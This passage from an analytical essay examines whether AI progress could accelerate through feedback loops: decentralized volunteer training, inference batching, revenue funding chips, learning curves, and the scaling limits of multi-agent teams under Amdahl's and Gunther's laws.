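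The largest project of this kind was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. When it began studying the COVID-19 virus in 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale*, estimated its peak at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or about 10^18 calculations per second, five times the peak of the fastest supercomputer of the time. They assumed every volunteer had an old, slow chip; a less cautious estimate is 2.43 exaFLOPS. Many volunteers left after the first wave of the pandemic, and the network has since run at a small fraction of its peak.

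Volunteer networks constantly lose members. *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* (2006) found that a computer stayed in a project for 91 days on average, so a network of a million computers would have to recruit about 11,000 a day to stay the same size. The true figure is somewhat lower, because a computer counted as new whenever its owner reset the software. About one PC in a thousand took part in any project at the time, and the paper suggested that this share could grow 10-fold or 100-fold. Folding@home did not reach a million devices until 2020, when the pandemic brought in new volunteers.

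### Why training is harder to share

Folding@home's computers contact the server only when they start and finish a piece of work, which takes tens of minutes to a few days. The chips that train a large model have to exchange results much more often. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does), and share that update with one another before starting the next batch. In a data centre this can happen several times a second.

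Suppose each update is 20 gigabytes, enough for five billion 32-bit numbers. A home line that carries 100 megabits per second would take about 27 minutes to send it. In a run with 60,000 updates, sending alone would take about three years. The links between machines in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes per second and would send the same update in a second or two. More volunteers would not help, because each would have to send an update of the same size.

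The problem gets worse as models grow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years if computers exchanged full updates at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed.

### Sending less, and less often

Developers have greatly reduced this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each computer trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the copies are combined, with only a small loss in quality.

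Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each contributor divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, or about 146-fold. Contributors added most of what they had left out to their next update, so little of it was lost for good.

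With the same compression, the 20-gigabyte update would take 11 seconds to send instead of 27 minutes, and Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged updates only once every 30 steps. However, each contributor also had to download everyone else's updates. On 100-megabit lines, this would take each contributor about three and a half minutes per round in a group of twenty and about three hours in a group of a thousand, so a larger group would need another way to combine its updates.

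Even on a fast connection, extra computers become less useful as their number grows, because copies of the model that train separately drift apart and combining them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI reports that going from one DiLoCo node (a participating computer or cluster) to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same quality. Doubling the number of nodes would then add about 75% to the useful compute instead of 100%. This is still a much better return than most user data seem to offer, though going from eight nodes to 10,000 is a long extrapolation.

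DiLoCo requires every node to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, splits the model between computers instead. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model into seven stages, so each computer needed to hold only a few layers and passed its results to the next stage. They designed the model so these results could be compressed 100-fold. The method suits larger models better because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, so computers spend less of their time idle.

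Reinforcement learning may suit lent machines even better. Much of the work is having a model attempt problems, which a program then scores, and one computer's attempts don't depend on another's. Prime Intellect, another company in this field, used more than 800 nodes this way for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. This division of work is close to SETI@home's, but Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

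### The largest runs

Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of training data. The table uses this rule for Consilience and Covenant-72B and published figures for the other two.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 data-centre chips |
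| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 contributors at a time, open to anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus 44 of the company's own |

Covenant-72B was the largest training run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues reported it in March 2026. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, was much smaller but could use less powerful machines.

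In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch AI described, so it didn't change this comparison much. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest data-centre runs had grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and staying on the 20-fold trend would require a run of about 10^25 calculations by spring 2027.

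Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last long enough. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, using the higher estimate of its power. OpenAI used a similar amount of compute to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. But Folding@home reached that level only in an emergency, and its protein simulations didn't lose efficiency by exchanging updates, as AI training would. Epoch AI thinks the largest networks could still grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but does not expect internet runs to match the largest data-centre runs this decade.

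A single donor can supply more computing power than all of these contributors together. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project whose computing power came from the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang. The planned run uses 23 billion parameters at a time and 18 trillion tokens, so it requires about 2.5 × 10^24 calculations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

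### Who the contributors were

Few of the contributors to the largest runs look like ordinary users. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run, and Lidin and colleagues expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so in practice "open to anyone" meant anyone who owned or rented a small data-centre system.

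It is harder to tell whether contributors to Pluralis-8B lent their own computers. Avraham and colleagues limited outside contributors mainly to consumer and workstation graphics cards, and 55% of the 330 contributing nodes had one of two high-end gaming cards. But the median node had 504 gigabytes of memory, while a gaming PC typically has 16 or 32, and a fifth of the nodes used the L40S, a data-centre card. Many of these machines were probably rented or belonged to professionals, even when they had gaming cards.

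The run also depended on the company's own computers, which handled the first and last stages alone and took part in every stage in between.

Home users can train a model together if it is small enough. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long et al., 2026) describes an earlier project in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished a training run in 22 days. A single standard server with eight data-centre chips would have needed over three months. The time saved is useful to a research group, but leading developers use many thousands of servers.

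### Does a better model attract more machines?

For the loop to work, more machines must improve the model, and the better model must attract more machines. There is reasonable evidence that more machines improve the model. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 32.7% for the much smaller INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B had fewer contributors than expected, so its developers had to lengthen the training schedule to process the planned data.

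More compute does not guarantee a better model, however. Consilience used about five times as much as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2% on the same test, about what guessing would score. Extra machines can also slow learning. The last stage of Pluralis-8B was holding up the rest, but Avraham and colleagues chose not to add computers there because the additional copies would have drifted apart. They admitted at most about 60 outside machines at a time. Each new user offered a machine, as the argument requires, but 404 of the 612 clients that tried to join never got in.

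None of these projects shows the second link. SETI@home grew because of media coverage and Folding@home because of a pandemic. Some SETI@home volunteers bought powerful computers to climb its leader boards, so users did encourage one another to contribute more, but through competition rather than better results. New clients kept trying to join Pluralis-8B as the model improved, but only tens were active on a typical day, and nothing indicates that the improvement drew them. In the model of users and quality, β is above zero for lent machines, at least up to some number of them, but there is no evidence that α is, and if α is zero, the loop gain is also zero.

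The quality of Covenant AI's model gave people little reason to lend their computers, because the company released it under an open licence and anyone can use it without contributing. The model was also roughly level with Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023, and people could already download much better models. A volunteer training run would have to produce something that people want and cannot easily get elsewhere before its quality could attract many machines.

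### Paying for lent machines

Payment gives people a reason to lend their computers even if they never use the model. Covenant-72B's contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency token. A program tested samples of their updates by measuring the model's error before and after applying each one. It also compared how much an update improved the model on the contributor's assigned data and on other data, which helped catch people who copied someone else's work. Lidin and colleagues credit the rewards with bringing in replacements quickly when contributors left.

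Tokens can attract lenders before a model has any customers, because a token's price depends partly on what buyers expect to happen later. This could help a network get started, but lenders may also join or leave for reasons unrelated to the model. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor after a dispute over who really controlled the network, and Bittensor's token fell 15% before partly recovering, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

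A more durable arrangement would pay lenders from what the model earns. Pluralis wants to make this possible by ensuring that no contributor holds the complete model. People would then have to use it through the network, and its value would stay with the contributors. A better model could earn more, pay lenders more and so attract more machines. Pluralis-8B tested the training method but not the plan to earn money from the model and share it with lenders.

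Home users may not benefit from lending their computers. To make a profit, they have to earn more than the electricity costs while competing with data centres that do the same work more efficiently. *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (Tom's Hardware) describes companies that want to pay for the use of such machines but have yet to show that this is profitable. *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covers a Microsoft patent for training AI on idle gaming PCs and possibly rewarding their owners.

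Bitcoin shows how far payment can expand a network. Epoch AI values its equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build a data centre that could train a leading model. Bitcoin began on ordinary home computers. As the rewards grew, companies with warehouses full of specialised machines took over most of the work.

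## Sharing data centres and paying for more chips

Most people who use AI send requests to a data centre rather than lending their own machines. They share its chips with other users, and many pay for the service. Sharing increases each chip's output, up to a point, and the payments can fund more chips.

### Many users on the same chips

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory and calculate with them. All users need the same weights, so the chips can read them once for many users. Engineers call this batching.

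Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and calculating takes 0.1 milliseconds per user. The chips can do both at once, so each step, which produces one token for each user, takes as long as the slower of the two. A single user gets a token every 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second, and the circuits that calculate are idle almost all the time. With 200 users, the calculation also takes 20 milliseconds. Each user still gets 50 tokens a second, so the chips produce 10,000 in total, 200 times as many as with one user. Adding more users beyond that slows everyone down without raising the total. With 400 users, the calculation takes 40 milliseconds, so each user gets 25 tokens a second and the total is still 10,000.

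The example leaves out the working memory that a model keeps for each conversation. Users can't share this memory, so the chips have to read it separately for each one. If each read takes 0.05 milliseconds, the chips need 400 users instead of 200 to reach 10,000 tokens a second. If it takes 0.2 milliseconds, as it might in a long conversation, they can never produce more than 5,000 tokens a second, however many users there are.

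According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 stops benefiting from more users at about 870 simultaneous users if each request contains 8,000 tokens. With requests of 25,000 tokens, which are typical for coding agents, it stops at about 130. Epoch AI also estimated that if the world's newest Nvidia chips had all run this model at the end of 2025, they could have produced 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token requests but only 500 million with 128,000-token requests. Long agent tasks therefore need far more hardware for each word of output than short questions do.

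Many large models also group weights into "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that such a model needs many more simultaneous users before they share much of the reading. Suppose each layer has 256 experts and each token uses eight. With 32 users, the average expert serves one user at a time, so users share little of the reading. For the average expert to serve 200 users, 6,400 people must be waiting for text at once. If a typical user spends two minutes a day waiting for text, the service needs about 4.6 million daily users.

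*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (March 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek serves a model of this kind. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many machines, so each chip holds only a few and reads less data, and it combines requests into very large batches. This design makes the system more complicated because the machines have to send data to one another.

Engineers outside DeepSeek reproduced the method on rented machines with eight chips each. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per machine, enough for about 1,100 people at 20 tokens a second each. An hour of that output would have sold for about $176 at DeepSeek's list price for its R1 model. Renting the machine for that hour at $2 per chip would have cost $16, not counting the other machines needed to process the prompts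 first. If the same machine had served one person at 50 tokens a second, the hour's output would have sold for 39 cents.

DeepSeek's own figures for a whole day also put potential revenue far above cost. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives a daily cost of $87,072, enough to pay for about 1,800 chips at $2 an hour each. Daily revenue would have been $562,027 if DeepSeek had charged R1's price for every token. It earned less because its website and app were free, its other model was cheaper, and it gave discounts at night.

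Another limit, reflected in the night discounts, is that people tend to use a service at the same times of day. If peak demand is twice the average, a company needs twice as many chips to serve everyone promptly than it would if demand were steady. Users in other time zones help fill the quiet hours, and the company can also use idle chips for research.

Batching is therefore a strong reason for a small service to grow, and it explains why a data centre can serve a model much more cheaply than a home computer can. But a service with a billion users already fills its batches, so doubling in size would take about twice as many chips. Further growth in users might make it economical to serve models with many more experts, which would improve capability, but only modestly compared with the first 200-fold gain.

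### From payments to new chips

Once the batches are full, more users can help by paying for more hardware. Their payments drive the financial loop that 80,000 Hours described, from revenue to chips to better AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls it the "compute feedback loop". One pass through the loop has five steps, and the delays given here are rough.

1. Users pay. Companies collect subscriptions monthly and usage fees within weeks.
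2. The revenue, or the prospect of it, persuades investors and lenders to provide more money. This takes weeks or months.
3. AI developers and cloud companies order chips. Delivery takes months, or more than a year if suppliers are short of parts.
4. Builders put up data centres and connect them to power, which usually takes one to three years. If the existing chip factories are full, new ones take several years.
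5. The developer trains a larger model, tests it and releases it. This takes some months, and then the new model has to win customers.

Some steps overlap, but a full pass probably takes at least about two years, and longer if it depends on new factories. In a three-year takeoff, there would be time for one pass, or perhaps two.

Companies shorten the wait by ordering chips before the users who will pay for them arrive. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

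Ordering chips early removes the delay between revenue and orders, but it makes the loop depend on forecasts, and the company still has to pay for the chips if the users don't come.

### Customers' money and investors' money

According to an estimate by You and Bye, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had roughly tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

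These are run rates, which extend recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions. This gave $81 billion on 31 October. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that this was about 14% more than a month earlier. Anthropic recorded revenue of $17.0 billion from July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

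OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in the autumn, but OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. The $70 billion figure that journalists reported for OpenAI in September was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

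Revenue growth can also stop. OpenAI's annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and the company was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic has told investors to expect its growth to slow, possibly sharply.

The share of Anthropic's costs that customers cover depends on the period and on which costs are counted. For 2025, Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, so customers would cover less than half of its costs, even excluding interest and depreciation. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss was $567 million, so customers covered about 97% of its operating costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that those costs included nearly $10 billion for compute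 and infrastructure.

Anthropic's upcoming bills are much larger, with about $70.7 billion of its commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its annualised revenue in the September quarter was about $68 billion. If sales stopped growing, these payments would use up all its revenue, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses. In November Anthropic planned to sell up to $64.4 billion of shares, which would cover most of one year's commitments.

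Investment is sometimes hard to tell apart from revenue that comes from users. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of their investment comes back to them as cloud revenue. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of that renting the company's chips, the cloud business appears to have grown by $8 billion even though none of that money came from users.

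Most of the money for new data centres comes from a handful of large technology companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, including some for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of older systems. In the United States, spending on data-centre buildings, not counting the servers inside, reached an annual pace of $85 billion, 73% more than a year earlier (Downing, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, 2026).

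By comparison, You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning revenue of about $175 billion a year in June. Even if all of it had gone into construction, it would have paid for only a quarter of that capital spending. The comparison is a little unfair, since a data centre earns money for years after its owner has paid for it. But someone has to pay first, and so far the technology companies have done so largely from the profits of older businesses such as advertising, online shops and office software. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to fund further growth in spending from savings, borrowing, new shares or higher revenue.

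### Learning curves and video games

Buyers can also make chips cheaper for later buyers. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. Costs fall because workers get faster, engineers find faults in the process, and factories waste less material. The engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern, called a learning curve, in 1936 for aircraft, where the labour needed for each plane fell by about 20% per doubling.

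Cost is proportional to N^(−b), where N is the number of units made so far. A fall of 20% per doubling corresponds to b = 0.32. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many units, cut the cost to 11% of its starting value.

Each doubling of cumulative output requires making as many units as have been made so far, so how fast the cost falls depends on how fast output grows. If sales and cumulative output both grow 2.5-fold a year, the cost falls by about 25% a year. If a factory has already made ten years' worth of output at its current rate and keeps to that rate, the cost falls by only 3% in the next year.

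Cheaper chips attract more buyers, so this is a feedback loop too. If prices fall in proportion to costs and each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%, then sales are proportional to N^(0.32ε), and the growth exponent p is 0.32ε. Growth is faster than exponential only if ε is above 3.1, which means that a 10% price cut has to raise sales by about 39%. Demand for computing does respond strongly to price. Axios notes that costs are plummeting while total spending keeps climbing, because use rises faster than costs fall. But better models have also increased demand, so the rise in spending doesn't measure ε.

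Prices don't always follow costs. When factories can't keep up, more demand makes chips more expensive. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that the short-term price of renting compute rose by more than 40% from its low point in February 2026. So in the short run, each new buyer can leave less for the others, even if their combined demand makes chips cheaper in the long run.

People who played video games paid for much of the early development of the chips now used for AI. Nvidia designed its graphics chips to draw game images, which requires doing the same simple calculations for millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple calculations that can run in parallel. In 2007 Nvidia released software that made it easier to use the chips for other work, and in 2012 researchers in Toronto trained a record-breaking image-recognition network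 on two gaming cards. Nvidia's data-centre business overtook its gaming business only in the year to January 2023.

The case supports the claim that a large group of users can pay for technology that none of them asked for. But there was no feedback loop until people who wanted AI began to buy the chips themselves. Better AI did not bring in more gamers, at least not at first, and more than a decade passed between the first popular graphics chips and the network of 2012.

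### How fast computing capacity is growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, doubling in less than five months. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

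If sales keep doubling every nine months, they will be 16 times as large in three years. That is very fast exponential growth, but in a loop that is becoming explosive, each doubling takes less time than the last. Sales now take almost twice as long to double as they did before.

Capacity for particular kinds of work can grow faster than raw computing power. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its computing power rose 2.6-fold. Agents work with long texts, so they depend heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips, and newer chips do both much faster. Part of this gain comes from replacing hardware poorly suited to the work, and Li expects the pace to slow.

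Demand seems to be growing faster still. Epoch AI estimated in May that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number people used was growing about tenfold. If the two started out equal and kept growing at these rates, after a year people would want about three times as many tokens as the chips could produce. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models. But demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

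Chip supply cannot simply follow demand, mainly because factory capacity is limited. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the capacity to make fast memory and join it to the processors limited AI chip production, not the capacity to make the processors themselves. Another million paying users could not have increased chip production that year, though they could have changed who got the chips.

### How much of the growth users caused

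Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI. This surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose users showed other companies that people wanted such products. Those companies bought chips because they expected much larger sales. OpenAI's customers can't have paid for the chips, since they were paying only about $1 billion a year in 2023. Nvidia had also just brought out a much better chip, the H100, which would have increased the computing power sold even without ChatGPT.

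Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the developers of the leading models probably use less than half of all AI compute. The rest goes to many smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing which adverts and videos to show people. Demand for chatbots and coding agents therefore accounts for only some of the AI hardware.

A crude calculation suggests how strong the link from revenue to chips might be. In 2025 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold, while the computing power of chips sold grew about 2.5-fold a year. If revenue had caused all the growth in chips, each 1% of extra revenue would have brought about 0.6% more computing power. The true figure is probably lower, since large companies had other reasons to buy, but it could be higher if the chips this revenue paid for have yet to arrive. The loop has two more links, from compute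 to better AI and from better AI to revenue. If the first link has a strength of 0.6, the strengths of the other two would have to multiply to about 1.7 for the loop gain to reach 1.

Revenue has recently become a better guide to what users want, because customers now cover most of Anthropic's running costs. If revenue keeps tripling, users could soon be paying for a large share of new chips as well as giving others a reason to buy them. The growth rate of chip sales would still depend on chip factories. Revenue growth at the two companies sped up from 2025 to 2026, but there is no sign that growth in chip sales did.

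For a while, the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Once they use most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

### Serving users or doing research

A chip running a model for a customer cannot train a new one at the same time. About a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to running models, and *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* puts the present share at half or more. Developers would prefer that share not to rise further, because they expect today's models to look poor within a year and want the revenue mainly to pay for the next ones.

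If customers use a rising share of compute, this can cancel much of the growth in hardware available for research. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, with 25 for customers and 75 for research, and a year later has 250 units. If customers still use a quarter, research compute grows 2.5-fold, to about 188 units. If they use half, it grows to 125. If they use 70%, it stays at 75, and all the added compute goes to customers.

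Users also pay more than it costs to serve them. If half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter went on serving customers, that cost about $5 billion, or 30 cents for every dollar of revenue. Some of the remaining revenue went to cloud providers and staff, but much of it could pay for research.

A new customer uses chips immediately, but the customer's payment buys chips that may not arrive for a year or two. A sudden rush of users can therefore slow research first and speed it up later. The effect is stronger with agents, which Anthropic says use more computing resources than its other products. Some of this use comes from the developers' own researchers, who now run agents on a large scale.

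A company that is short of chips can raise its prices, limit each customer's use, or move people to smaller models. Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. These measures leave more compute for research by holding back the growth in use that is supposed to drive the loop.

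## Adding subsystems and AI agents

The chips that users pay for can run more AI agents as well as train better models. Adding agents could keep a network growing after it runs out of new users, but they would have to keep making the whole network more capable, which depends on how well its parts work together.

### How a part can add more than its share

Adding agents can make a system smarter by letting each one specialise. An agent that handles only tax questions can work with a short set of relevant documents, while a general agent has to find them among everything it has read. New parts can also combine with old ones. A program that reads scanned pages is useful alone, but it also gives the network's translation and bookkeeping programs new material. The number of possible pairs of parts grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, as it does with users, though most of those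 pairs will be useless.

Adding a program that checks answers may have the largest effect. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts. If a hundred agents try independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), but nobody can tell which answer is right. A checker, such as a proof checker in mathematics, makes the group useful by identifying any correct answer, though it would be of little use without the agents' attempts.

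### Limits on parallel work

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and two of those hours go to steps that can't be divided among workers, such as choosing the overall design. If 49 workers split the other 98 hours of work evenly, the whole job takes four hours. Even with a million workers, it takes slightly over two hours.

Amdahl's law describes this limit. If σ (sigma) is the share of the work that people cannot divide, N members produce this many times the output of one:

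C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1))

With σ = 0.02, output can never exceed 50 times that of one member. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) traces the law to a 1967 paper by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, and describes how Neil Gunther later extended it to systems where coordination costs more than the added members contribute. Gunther's law is:

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

- **N**, on top, is what the group would produce if its members never held one another up.
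- **σ(N − 1)** is the cost of contention, or waiting for something only one member can use at a time.
- **κN(N − 1)** is the cost of coherency, or keeping members' information consistent. It grows with the number of pairs, because any member's change may matter to any other. κ (kappa) is the cost per pair.

*Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives parallel text search as an example of a task where σ and κ are both close to zero. When κ is above zero, however, output peaks at N = √((1 − σ)/κ). The table uses σ = 0.02 and κ = 0.0005, which put the peak near 44 members.

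| Members | Output under Amdahl's law | Output under Gunther's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 44 | 23.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 40.2 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 1.9 |

Two hundred members produce slightly less than ten do. The cost per pair is tiny, but there are a great many pairs.

Some teams of AI agents follow a similar curve. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew with the square of the number of agents. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in logical reasoning was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared four designs with up to seven agents and found that middle-sized teams did best. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total with 20 agents than with 10,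 but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law because larger groups usually take on larger jobs. If the part of the job they can divide grows with the group, *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) gives output as σ + (1 − σ)N, which is about 98 for 100 members. This fits a service whose agents each help a different customer, but serving more customers doesn't make the system more capable. Agents that improve one shared system have to agree on its design and merge their changes, so contention and coherency slow them down again.

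### When agents repeat one another's mistakes

Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ (rho), averaging the answers of N agents reduces error only as much as averaging those of N/(1 + ρ(N − 1)) independent agents, a standard result in statistics. This is Amdahl's formula with ρ in place of σ. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred agents are worth fewer than five independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence, and whether adding more would raise that number or reach a fixed limit.

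Discussion between agents can make a group more or less accurate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) analyses a simple case in which each round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability *a* and misleads a right one with probability *b*. Accuracy then moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, accuracy moves towards 67%, so a group that starts at 50% improves, while one that starts at 80% gets worse. In an experiment with five copies of a small model, debate ended in unanimous wrong answers on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when the copies answered separately.

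### One agent with the same compute

A team of five agents uses at least five times as much compute as one agent answering once, so any advantage may come only from the extra compute. It is fairer to compare the team with one model that answers several times and takes the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies this way. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but taking the most common of five separate answers reached 74.7%. Across the nine studies, teams did no better in 74% of comparisons with repeated sampling or matched resources. Six of the studies were sceptical audits, so this figure probably overstates how often teams fail to do better.

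*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one of those audits, found that teams designed by software did worse than repeated sampling and cost up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts did better than those designed by software.

In theory, a single agent that makes the best possible use of all the information does at least as well as a team, because it could write the same messages the team would exchange and draw the same conclusion. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, giving single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning tokens for questions that require combining several facts. The single agent was best or statistically tied at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when the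 material is so long or noisy that one agent uses it badly.

The effect of adding agents depends heavily on the type of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of small team, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. The table gives average success for one agent and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

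| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Step-by-step planning | 57% | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. The planning task was to make objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while teams used much of their budget telling each other things they could all see.

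Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but the teams often used more of them. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports that teams with a central coordinator averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Some of the gain in finance may therefore have come from extra work.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Yang and Shi tested it on simulated customer service with a three-agent team under a token limit. The team scored 28 percentage points lower than a single agent on average, and did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. When they removed the limit in three cases, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times its typical number of tokens. However, the result counts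 against this team more than against teams in general, because the design had a serious flaw. The planning agent could not see how the tools worked, and only about a quarter of its orders to change records were carried out exactly as given.

### Teams that kept improving

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids much of the coherency penalty. Agents post findings to a shared store and search it when they need something. Each search returns only a few messages, ranked by relevance and by how often other agents have cited them, so agents don't have to read more as the group grows.

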